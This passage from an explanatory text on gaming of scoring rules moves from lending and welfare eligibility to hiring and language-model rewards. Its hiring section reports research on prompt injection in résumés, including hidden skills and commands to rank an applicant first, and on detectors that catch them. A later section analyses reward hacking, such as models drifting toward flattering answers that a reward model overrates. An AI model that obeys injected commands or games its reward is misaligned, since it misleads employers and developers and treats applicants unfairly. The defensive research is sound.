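All the officers at this bank had the same kind of bonus, so the study can't show how they would have behaved on a fixed salary. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examined a controlled experiment in which a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. Officers made 31 per cent more loans, the loans were 15 per cent larger, and default rates rose by 28 per cent.

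### Lenders that stop asking questions

A lender can make a score less reliable without changing any of the recorded facts. In *securitisation*, lenders sell loans to investors, who bear most of the risk of default. Investors can see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, but not what a careful lender might learn from an interview, such as that the borrower may soon lose their job. A lender has good reason to find this out if it keeps the loan, but gains little if it sells it.

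Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, tested this on American subprime mortgages. Lenders securitised about 35 per cent of these loans between 1997 and 2000, and about 70 per cent afterwards. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, which investors could see, explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost half by 2006.

The researchers fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6 per cent would default within two years, but 13.9 per cent did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, about whom a lender can learn most by asking further questions. From 2003, they were also larger for loans with little documentation. When the researchers used the same method to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and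 2000, before securitisation grew rapidly, the average error was close to zero.

Falling house prices also contributed to defaults on the later loans. To allow for this, the researchers refitted the model each year and then gave it the actual change in house prices over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known. The table shows by how many percentage points the actual default rate exceeded the predicted one.

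| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted with each year's data | Refitted model that also knows future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting helped but didn't solve the problem. The theorem on retraining assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. These lenders were selling a growing share of their loans, so the same model could produce different data over time.

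Borrowers might instead have inflated their credit scores, in which case the scores should have dropped soon after they got the loan. In a separate dataset, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, while the default model made its largest errors for borrowers with low ones. The credit score therefore seems to have stayed more reliable than its relationship with default. Rajan and colleagues' explanation, in the 2015 version of the paper, is that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported facts, even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower. The lenders resemble the teacher who neglects whatever the test doesn't measure.

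The study compares different years and has no data on how many loans each lender sold. Other changes in the mortgage market could therefore account for part of the remaining error.

### The dispute over the 620 cut-off

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) compared loans to borrowers just above and just below a FICO score of 620. They argued that investors were more willing to buy loans made to borrowers who scored at least 620. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are nearly identical, but a lender that expects to sell the second borrower's loan has less reason to investigate that borrower.

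In more than a million securitised home loans from 2001 to 2006, they found more than twice as many poorly documented loans just above a score of 620 as just below. The loans just above the line defaulted 10 to 25 per cent more often, although the borrowers had slightly better scores. The average default rate was 5 per cent, so the difference was between half a percentage point and one point. For fully documented loans, the number of loans jumped at 600 instead, with no significant difference in defaults. This fits the theory, because full documentation leaves less for a lender to discover.

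In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) offer a different explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had issued guidelines on using credit scores. In 1995, Freddie Mac told lenders to carry out a basic review of applicants with scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. The software that most lenders used to assess applications included these cut-offs. Lenders would therefore have checked a borrower at 619 more carefully than one at 621 even if they planned to keep both loans.

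Such a rule can make sense because an investigation has a fixed cost. Suppose it costs 1 per cent of the loan and identifies half of the people who would default, and that a default loses the whole loan. Investigating then pays only if an applicant's chance of default is above 2 per cent. Applicants just below that threshold are not investigated, and about 2 per cent of them will default. Applicants just above it are investigated, which removes half the defaulters, so only about 1 per cent of the approved loans will default. The default rate therefore jumps at the cut-off even if no loans are sold.

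Bubb and Kaufman tested the two explanations on data that included loans that lenders had kept. At credit scores of both 620 and 660, the number of loans and the default rate jumped, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. The cut-offs also still affected lending in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for these securities had shut down. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitised loans, so they couldn't use it to check whether the share sold changed at 620.

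Keys and colleagues replied that only private investors used the 620 rule, and that Bubb and Kaufman had hidden its effect by including loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets weren't separate, because 18 per cent of loans in their main sample for 2003 to 2007 had belonged to one of the two companies at one time and to private securitisers at another. They also objected to studying poorly documented loans by themselves, because the amount of documentation a lender demands is part of its screening. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) later used data on both securitised and bank-held loans and again concluded that securitisation had affected screening for poorly documented subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and how quickly lenders could sell them.

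Both sides agree that lenders checked borrowers less carefully just above 620 and that more of those loans defaulted as a result. They disagree about whether lenders did this because of the prospect of selling the loans. The share of loans sold did not jump at 620, which is a serious problem for the original study, so the cut-off is weaker evidence of gaming by lenders than the errors in the default models are.

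### Letting lenders choose the score

A newer dispute concerns which score mortgage lenders may use. Lenders that sold loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac long had to use FICO scores. In July 2025, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead. Supporters argue that competition will make scores cheaper and that VantageScore can help people with short credit histories by counting rent payments. Critics, including FICO, argue that lenders will choose whichever score makes a borrower look safer.

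Suppose the two scores use the same scale, and each equals the borrower's true standing plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is too high by about 11 points on average.

If every lender always chose the higher score, a buyer could subtract 11 points from it and get a slightly more accurate measure than a single score gives, with a typical error of about 16.5 points instead of 20. As with the search engine and its websites, that correction fails if some lenders pick the higher score for each loan and others always use the same score. Real scores rely on much the same credit records, so their errors overlap and lenders gain less by choosing between them. Requiring each lender to use one score for all its loans would preserve price competition and remove most of the opportunity for gaming.

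### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using interviews about housing, education, family and income to give each household a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that calculated the score, but municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers.

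In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003. At first, many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply around local elections. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which didn't affect anyone's benefits, showed no such gap.

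Most recorded scores matched what the formula gave for the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually changed the answers rather than the final number. Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 per cent fell below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry worker.

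Families may also have lied in their interviews, but they could hardly have produced that pattern alone. Camacho and Conover suggest that local politicians lowered scores to win votes. Mayors couldn't serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. Within the same municipality, the jump at 47 was larger when the previous mayoral election had been closer. There was also some evidence that the jump was smaller in places with more community organisations and newspaper readers, where cheating was presumably riskier.

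Unlike the researchers in Kenya, the government didn't release its formula at random. But it is hard to think of another reason for a jump at exactly 47 soon after officials learned how to calculate the score. The formula was also more useful to officials than it would have been to most families, because officials already controlled the answers.

### Indonesia's question about televisions

Indonesia has a similar system but keeps its formula secret. Every three or four years, interviewers ask some 25 million households what they own, and the government uses the answers to decide who should receive aid. If families fully understood the formula, it would act like a tax of about 15 per cent on their spending. People might hide their possessions or stop buying them. When England and Scotland taxed windows in the 18th and 19th centuries, for instance, people boarded them up.

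For *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues persuaded the government to vary the 2015 questionnaire at random across all 34 provinces. Households in half the provinces had to say whether they owned a flat-screen television, and the others had to say how many rooms their home had. Households also had to answer a question about either active mobile phone SIM cards or modern toilets. The government didn't use these new questions in its formula, but households had no way of knowing that.

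About six months later, a separate national survey asked people in every province about all four items. Where the earlier census had asked about televisions, households were 16 per cent less likely to report owning one, even though this survey had nothing to do with aid. The other three questions had no detectable effect, and the difference for televisions had disappeared a year later.

Banerjee and colleagues then checked whether people really owned fewer televisions. Retailers' data showed no fall in television sales where the census had asked about televisions, and phone companies' records showed no fall in active SIM cards. The SIM card estimate was less precise, but the sales data implied that at least 94 per cent of the drop in reported televisions came from misreporting. Apparently families easily left televisions out of their answers but didn't think it worthwhile to go without one.

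The experiment shows how people respond when one question is added to a census that already covers 34 types of housing features and possessions, and nobody outside government knows how much each counts. A public rule that denied aid to anyone with a television might affect sales much more. The study also can't show how many families hid televisions from the census, because the other provinces' questionnaires didn't include televisions.

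### What gave way and who was responsible

| Case | Who responded to the rule | What gave way | What held up better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Borrowers, with help from companies that sold access to accounts | The age and quality of listed accounts | The borrower's own record of missed payments |
| Reported assets | Mortgage borrowers | Assets that nobody verified | Assets that somebody had verified |
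| European bank | Loan officers | Debts and expenses | Income and assets |
| Subprime mortgages | Lenders | The link between credit scores and default | Predictions for fully documented loans |
| Colombia | Mainly local officials, it appears | Answers to the poverty questionnaire | Surveys that didn't affect benefits |
| Indonesia | Households | Reported televisions | Television purchases |

In most of these cases, someone could change a record without changing the fact behind it, as the loan officer did by entering €13,000 less debt. The subprime mortgages are the exception, because the score could remain correct while lenders stopped looking for problems it didn't cover.

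Intermediaries also have advantages that the usual single-subject model leaves out. A borrower who applies for one loan may never find out where the cut-off is, but the average loan officer in Berg and colleagues' data handled 43 applications and could test different figures on each. Changing an entry took almost no effort, though it carried the risk of an audit. Using features that are harder for borrowers to change would do little to stop this as long as the officer still enters the figures. The bank would do better to keep and review every attempt, or to tie part of the officer's bonus to repayment.

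## Gaming in hiring

Job applicants write most of the record that an employer scores, so they can change it without help from a loan officer or a local official. Many employers now use language models to read résumés, pick out skills and experience, and rank the applicants. In response, some applicants add text that the software will read but a human won't notice. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when someone puts text in a document to change what a language model does with it.

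### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) carried out the first large count of such attacks. They worked with hireEZ, a recruitment software company. It supplied 83,277 résumés from its candidate-matching product (July 2024 to November 2025) and 113,405 from employers' applicant-tracking systems (July 2019 to December 2025). The researchers' software flagged 2,030 of these résumés, or about 1 per cent.

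Very few of the hidden passages contained instructions for the model. In the two datasets, 90.5 and 95.7 per cent of the flagged résumés hid only professional content, most often a list of skills. By these figures, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command, such as to recommend the applicant.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden skills are more reliable than commands. Screening software often turns a résumé into a list of skills and compares it with the job's requirements. A hidden skill ends up on the list, but a command may be left out. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the fact that applicants were already hiding skills in 2019, when the software they wanted to fool mostly searched for keywords.

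The finding matters for defence because general security tools look for commands. In a test on 10,000 résumés, two existing tools caught only 7 and 5 per cent of those with hidden text. A third tool caught 87 per cent, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms were correct.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built two detectors of their own. The *hybrid* detector uses rules to find text that a reader would struggle to see, then asks a language model whether somebody hid it on purpose. The *visual* detector gives a model pictures of the pages and the text extracted from the file, then asks which text is missing from the pictures. The researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand.

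| Verdict | Résumés | Checked by hand | Really had hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the hybrid detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the visual detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

About 86 per cent of the hybrid detector's alarms were correct, compared with 93 per cent of the visual detector's. The researchers used the hybrid detector for the full count because it costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé, less than 1 per cent of the visual detector's cost.

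They call the resulting 1 per cent a conservative lower bound, but it includes false alarms, and removing those would bring it down to about 0.9 per cent. The true figure could also be well above 1 per cent, because they checked only a small sample for missed cases. If the detectors had missed hidden text in 1 per cent of the résumés they passed, a random sample of 100 of those résumés would still contain no missed cases more than a third of the time.

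The paper's abstract describes hidden text as increasingly common, but the share of résumés containing it rose and then fell. In the tracking-system data, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and was back at 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the candidate-matching data, it fell from around 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall. The estimated number of such résumés in the matching product kept growing because more people were applying.

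These data don't show whether hidden text got anyone an interview, because the résumés came without hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to try hidden text on working systems. They also couldn't check whether applicants had the skills they listed in hidden text. A programmer who hides a list of programming languages they really know deceives the employer about the résumé's contents but not about their ability.

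### One user and many users

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding text to a résumé can raise an applicant's ranking. The researchers asked two language models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, then added one line to an applicant's résumé and asked again. The line either praised the applicant or told the model to rank them first. In some pools all ten applicants had five years' experience, while in others five had five years and five had ten.

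The table shows how many places an applicant gained on average when nobody else used the line.

| Applicant who used the line | Type of line | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| One of ten equals | Command | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed pool | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Less experienced, in a mixed pool | Command | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| More experienced, in a mixed pool | Praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
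| More experienced, in a mixed pool | Command | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The average place among ten equal applicants is 5.5, so an applicant can gain at most 4.5 places on average, by moving to first. With DeepSeek, one line of praise produced nearly that large a gain.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that the lines are less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, though a weaker applicant can occasionally overtake a stronger one. Their figures support this for praise and for commands to GPT-4o-mini, but suggest a worse problem with commands to DeepSeek. The five less experienced applicants started no lower than eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places put the one who used the command first or second on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

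The advantage disappeared when many applicants used the same line. In the pools of equals, DeepSeek moved almost no user up once about 80 per cent of the résumés contained it. Part of the reason is arithmetic, because a ranking has only one first place. Suppose k of ten equal applicants use a line that always puts them ahead of those who don't. They share the top k places, so their average gain is

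5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2.

A single user gains 4.5 places, five users gain 2.5 each, and ten users gain nothing. When k people use the line, those who don't use it lose k/2 places on average.

By the same arithmetic, however, an applicant who hasn't used the line can always gain 4.5 places by using it. If the other nine use it, the tenth ranks last without it and 5.5th on average with it. When everyone uses the line, the applicants as a group gain nothing, but each still has a reason to use it. Similarly, qualified borrowers had to buy points once the lender had raised its cut-off to allow for gaming.

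In the experiment the benefit shrank faster than this. By the arithmetic, if eight out of ten candidates used the line, most of those eight would still move up. DeepSeek may have given the line less weight when it appeared repeatedly. If so, a candidate who added it after many others had would gain less than 4.5 places. Baxi and colleagues didn't study what happened to the résumés without the line, so their results don't settle whether leaving it out becomes safe.

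If about one résumé in 100 contains hidden text, an applicant who uses it will usually be the only one in a pool of ten, which is when the experiments found the largest gains. But the experiments tested hidden praise and commands, while real applicants mostly hide skills. A filter that passes every résumé with the right keywords doesn't rank applicants, so one applicant's hidden skills don't necessarily cancel out another's advantage until both compete for the same interview. The experiments also used invented résumés that differed only in years of experience, and newer models may respond differently.

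Employers can defend against hidden text fairly simply by comparing what the computer extracts with what a person would see on the page. Both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors now run in hireEZ's products. This comparison doesn't catch visible text that a language model has written for the applicant.

### What cover letters used to reveal

In most places, an applicant who asks a language model for a good cover letter breaks no rule. The letter may be accurate and the applicant well qualified. But employers learned something about applicants from cover letters partly because good ones took effort to write.

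The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly action can give an employer information about a worker. Suppose a letter tailored to the job increases a worker's expected earnings by $5. A worker who understands the job can write one in a few minutes, which costs $3 of their time. A worker who doesn't understand it would need much longer, which costs $8. Only the first worker writes the letter, so the employer can tell them apart even though the letter makes neither of them better at the job. If a language model lowers both costs to almost nothing, both workers send tailored letters and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

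*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this change on Freelancer.com, where workers around the world bid for short jobs. The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. It used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job description, from 0 to 18, and the site's click records to measure how long the worker spent reading the description and writing the proposal. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on this.

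| | Before ChatGPT (January 2021 to November 2022) | After (March to July 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for tailoring | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in price that helps a worker as much as a typical improvement in tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result for each point of tailoring | 1.7 percentage points | None |
| Extra chance of a five-star result if the worker spent twice as long applying | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

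(A "typical improvement" is one standard deviation, and the last two rows cover only workers who got the job.)

In 2024, workers who put effort into an application were still more likely to do the job well, but employers could no longer tell from the proposal who had made that effort. In April 2023, the site had introduced a button that writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Proposals written with this tool scored 11.9 on average, and among these, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower.

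*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) analyzed more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from the months around the same tool's launch. The researchers measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between the cover letter and the job description. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared them with everyone else. Using the tool improved tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and workers whose earlier letters had been the least tailored benefited most from access.

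After the tool launched, the link between tailoring a letter and employer contact weakened by 52 per cent, and the link with job offers vanished. The link with employer contact weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they gave less credit to all good letters, including those that workers had written themselves. Employers who had hired on the site before adjusted the most.

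Workers with access to the tool may have heard from employers slightly more often, but this result disappeared when Cui and colleagues allowed for modest differences in how the two groups would have fared anyway. A tool that makes everyone's letter look better gives no one much of an advantage, as with the added line in the ranking experiment.

Who gets hired may matter more than how many people are hired. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market using their pre-ChatGPT data, then simulated it with no written proposals for employers to learn from. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. This happened because able workers tended to charge more, and employers no longer had evidence that they were worth the higher price.

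These percentages are predictions for an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, the share that workers completed, or pay. This is compatible with the simulation, in which the market lost only 1 per cent of its total value because the harm fell mainly on able workers and the gains went to their cheaper rivals. But Cui and colleagues followed the market for only about five months after the launch and didn't measure the ability of those hired, so the 19 per cent prediction remains untested.

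### Screeners that prefer machine-written text

When an employer uses a language model to score résumés, the applicant's choice of writing tool can directly affect the score. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were in wide use. They had several models each write a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. They then showed a model its own summary and the human-written one for the same person, and asked which was stronger.

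The main models chose their own summaries far more often. After the researchers adjusted for differences in writing quality, the gap between the two selection rates was 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the model picked its own summary 91 times out of 100.

Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, and earlier research had linked it to models' ability to recognise their own writing. But much of it may be a preference for machine-written text in general. GPT-4o had the strongest preference for its own summaries over human writing, yet it showed no consistent preference for them over other models' summaries. DeepSeek-V3, however, did prefer its own summaries to those of two other models, by 69 points in one case and 28 in the other.

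If screening models favoured only their own writing, applicants would have to find out which model the employer used, but if they favour machine-written text in general, almost any model will help, and applicants who write their own résumés will be at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the screener's own model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

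The gaps may be smaller in real hiring. The screeners in the experiment received only the summaries and had to pick one, so a slight preference could decide every case. An employer's system would also have the work history, which differs between real applicants. The experiment used models of GPT-4o's generation, and newer models have since replaced them.

Two simple measures reduced the model's preference for its own writing over human writing by 17 to 63 per cent. One was to instruct the model to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance. The other was to combine its vote with those of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text.

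### Rewriting every résumé before scoring it

An employer could go further and rewrite every résumé to remove differences in writing before the screener sees them. The case for this follows from the theory in earlier sections. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites *Two Tickets Are Better than One*, a 2025 conference paper on fair hiring when applicants use language models strategically. Baxi and colleagues list work by Cohen and others from the same year among proposed safeguards.

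Suppose two applicants are equally qualified and their plain résumés would both score 70. Only one has access to a good language model, and using it to rewrite the résumé adds 10 points. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 75, only that applicant gets an interview. This is the problem of unequal manipulation costs again, because raising the score is easier for the applicant with the model.

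Now suppose the employer puts both résumés through the same model before scoring them. The plain one rises to 80, while the polished one stays near 80 because it is already in that style. If a second round of polishing adds 2 points, the gap between them is 2 instead of 10. The employer can then raise its cut-off to keep the number of interviews the same. An advantage that every applicant has doesn't distort the ranking, just as the 50 books didn't when every family bought them. A screener that scores its own model's writing higher would also stop favouring one applicant over the other, since both résumés would be in that style.

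The method equalises only the writing. An invented job would come out as well written as a real one, and skills listed in hidden text would survive unless the employer rewrote only the visible text. The model might also add or drop facts, which is why Xu and colleagues let their models rewrite only the summaries. Rewriting can't show the employer who took the trouble to understand the job, as cover letters used to. For a job that involves writing, it would destroy useful evidence of how well the applicant writes.

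### People who think a machine is judging them

Applicants can also change how they describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports the twelve experiments mentioned earlier on how people present themselves to an AI assessor. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Half heard that an AI would assess them, and half a person. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who expected the AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

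Nobody had told the participants what the AI would reward. They assumed it would give more weight to analysis than a human assessor would, and those who believed this most strongly changed their self-descriptions the most. In a later experiment, participants facing an AI described themselves as more analytical than those facing no assessment did, so the AI condition moved people away from their ordinary self-description.

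The researchers also advertised a real job for an event planner on Upwork, another freelancing site. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). The average was 4.41 among those told that AI would assess them and 4.02 among those told that a person would. The difference is modest, and the researchers couldn't guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two advertisements. In the survey of job applicants described earlier, the correlation between suspecting an algorithm and adjusting one's behaviour was only 0.12.

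An employer could ignore the shift if it were the same for everyone. In a representative sample of the US population, it was larger among younger people, so a ranking of applicants would depend partly on age. But this was the only statistically significant difference among the many the researchers tested, so it may be a coincidence.

Job applicants gamed personality tests long before employers used AI. Someone applying for an accounting job can guess the best answer to "I pay attention to detail" and easily tick it. Goergen and colleagues summarise earlier research on such faking, which found that it is common, can make assessments less valid and is associated with worse job performance. People are most likely to fake when they think they know both what the assessor is looking at and which answers will score well.

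Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require organisations to tell people about some uses of AI in assessment. This can trigger the second belief without giving people accurate information about what the system measures, so they may adapt their behaviour to a rule that doesn't exist. Telling them what it measures would correct the guess, but on a questionnaire it would also make the right answers easier to fake.

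### Signals that are still hard to fake

Applicants can now produce good writing, lists of skills and self-descriptions with almost no effort. Employers on Freelancer.com turned instead to workers' records on the site. Cui and colleagues report that after the writing tool appeared, the link between a worker's reputation score and being contacted by the employer became 22 per cent stronger. The score depends on reviews from past clients, so the usual way to raise it is to do paid work that clients like. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the score still predicted five-star results in 2024.

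In the period after ChatGPT's release, 84 per cent of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never been hired on the site, so they had no reputation there to rely on. These workers sent about a fifth of the applications, and a good proposal had been one of their few ways to stand out. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about workers explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Their model infers ability largely from the effort workers put into proposals, so the estimate may understate how much employers can learn from a worker's record.

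The time a worker spends on an application, which the site records, also continued to predict good work. It would probably stop doing so if the site showed it to employers, because workers could leave the job description open while they did something else. Time is informative now because nobody gains by faking it. The same was true of the number of books at home before any school counted them.

A limit on applications is harder to get around. When Cui and colleagues did their study, free members of Freelancer.com could make 6 bids a month, and members on the plan that included the writing tool could make 100. A worker who uses one of six bids has fewer left for other jobs, however easy the letter was to write, so the bid itself is evidence of some interest in the job. Without such limits, employers can receive too many applications to consider when letters take little effort to write. The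 average coding job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and employers considered a smaller share of them. However, a limited bid is evidence of interest rather than skill, and it is weaker evidence if people can pay for more bids.

An employer can test applicants' skill by watching them do a sample of the work. If the employer supervises the test and allows only the tools that the job allows, learning the skill is the easiest way to do well, as with the school exam. A programmer who will use a language model at work can use one in the test. None of these studies measured how well such tests resist gaming, and the tests take far more of an employer's time than reading a letter did. A short trial, paid for by the employer, would also let newcomers earn their first review.

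## Which lessons carry over to models trained on a reward

In theory, scoring loan applicants looks much like training a language model on a reward. The main difference is that an AI developer directly sets how hard it is for the model to raise its reward, while a lender can't decide how hard it is for an applicant to raise a credit score. Even estimating such difficulty took Björkegren and colleagues months of randomised payments in Nairobi.

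### A cost that the designer sets

A subject's best response x′ to a decision rule f maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′).

Training with a KL penalty aims for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where y is an answer written by the trained model, r(y) is its score and π₀ is the model's behaviour before this training. Both formulas subtract a charge for moving away from a starting point. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers, so it is large if the model often gives answers that used to be rare.

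*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the known solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a plain answer 90 per cent of the time and a flattering one 10 per cent, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2.

| Weight on the penalty, β | Share of flattering answers after training |
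|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

The developer can therefore choose how much the model games the reward, which no lender can do with its applicants. But the penalty has a weakness that many human manipulation costs don't. Suppose the model also gives a much better answer 1 per cent of the time, and this answer scores 2 as well. Flattery starts out ten times as common as the better answer, and it stays so at every β because the two earn the same reward.

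The school in the earlier example could get families to choose study over books because an hour of study and a shelf of books take different amounts of effort or money and affect the score differently. The KL penalty depends only on how rare a behavior is for the model, so it penalizes an unusual improvement as much as an equally unusual trick, and it only lightly penalizes a trick that the model already uses often.

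### Too much of a useful score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens as a model moves further from its starting point. Human ratings are expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers behind it used a large reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using two methods, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one.

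With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and
d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Best-of-n then works best at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the true score is back where it started. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

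A small example shows why the curve turns. Suppose a reward model scores each answer by its percentile among the model's usual answers, from 0 to 1. Every answer is worth exactly its score, except the top 5 per cent, which score well only because of the reward model's errors and are worth nothing.

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value | KL divergence |
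|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 3.17 |

With 64 answers, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is in the worthless 5 per cent, and the reward model will then pick it.

In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models and more ratings reduced the damage. A KL penalty was less useful. At any distance from the starting point, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about how today's models would behave.

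The formula also suggests how much it would help to collect fresh ratings during training, which is similar to retraining a decision system on people who have responded to its rule. If the developer updates the reward model k times over the same total distance, the true score rises by b·d·log k. Going from one update to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to a hundred. The researchers derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

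Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, a developer can look for the peak and stop there. The paper's algorithm does this using a sample of answers whose proxy and true scores are known. A developer can also choose among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher proxy scores, instead of always taking the top one.

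In one test, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. Choosing less greedily then raised the average true reward by 10 per cent compared with always taking the best-scoring of about 50 answers. This resembles Frankel and Kartik's lesson for lenders, which is to deliberately underuse an informative score. The AI developer has an easier task than a lender, whose competitors can undo its restraint on the same applicant. But the developer still needs some true scores, which may be expensive to obtain.

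### When the penalty costs almost nothing

A KL penalty can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that whether it does depends on how rare the reward model's largest errors are. Errors have a *heavy tail* if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose ordinary answers score about zero, and a few worthless ones get an enormous score t by mistake. The trained model can raise its average score by 10 if it gives those worthless answers with probability 10/t. The table shows the KL divergence this requires.

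| Mistaken score t | How often the original model gives such answers | How often the trained model does | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in t² (heavy tail) | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in t² (heavy tail) | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000 | e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1 in 100 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | e⁻ᵗ (light tail) | 1 in 100,000 | 10.0 |

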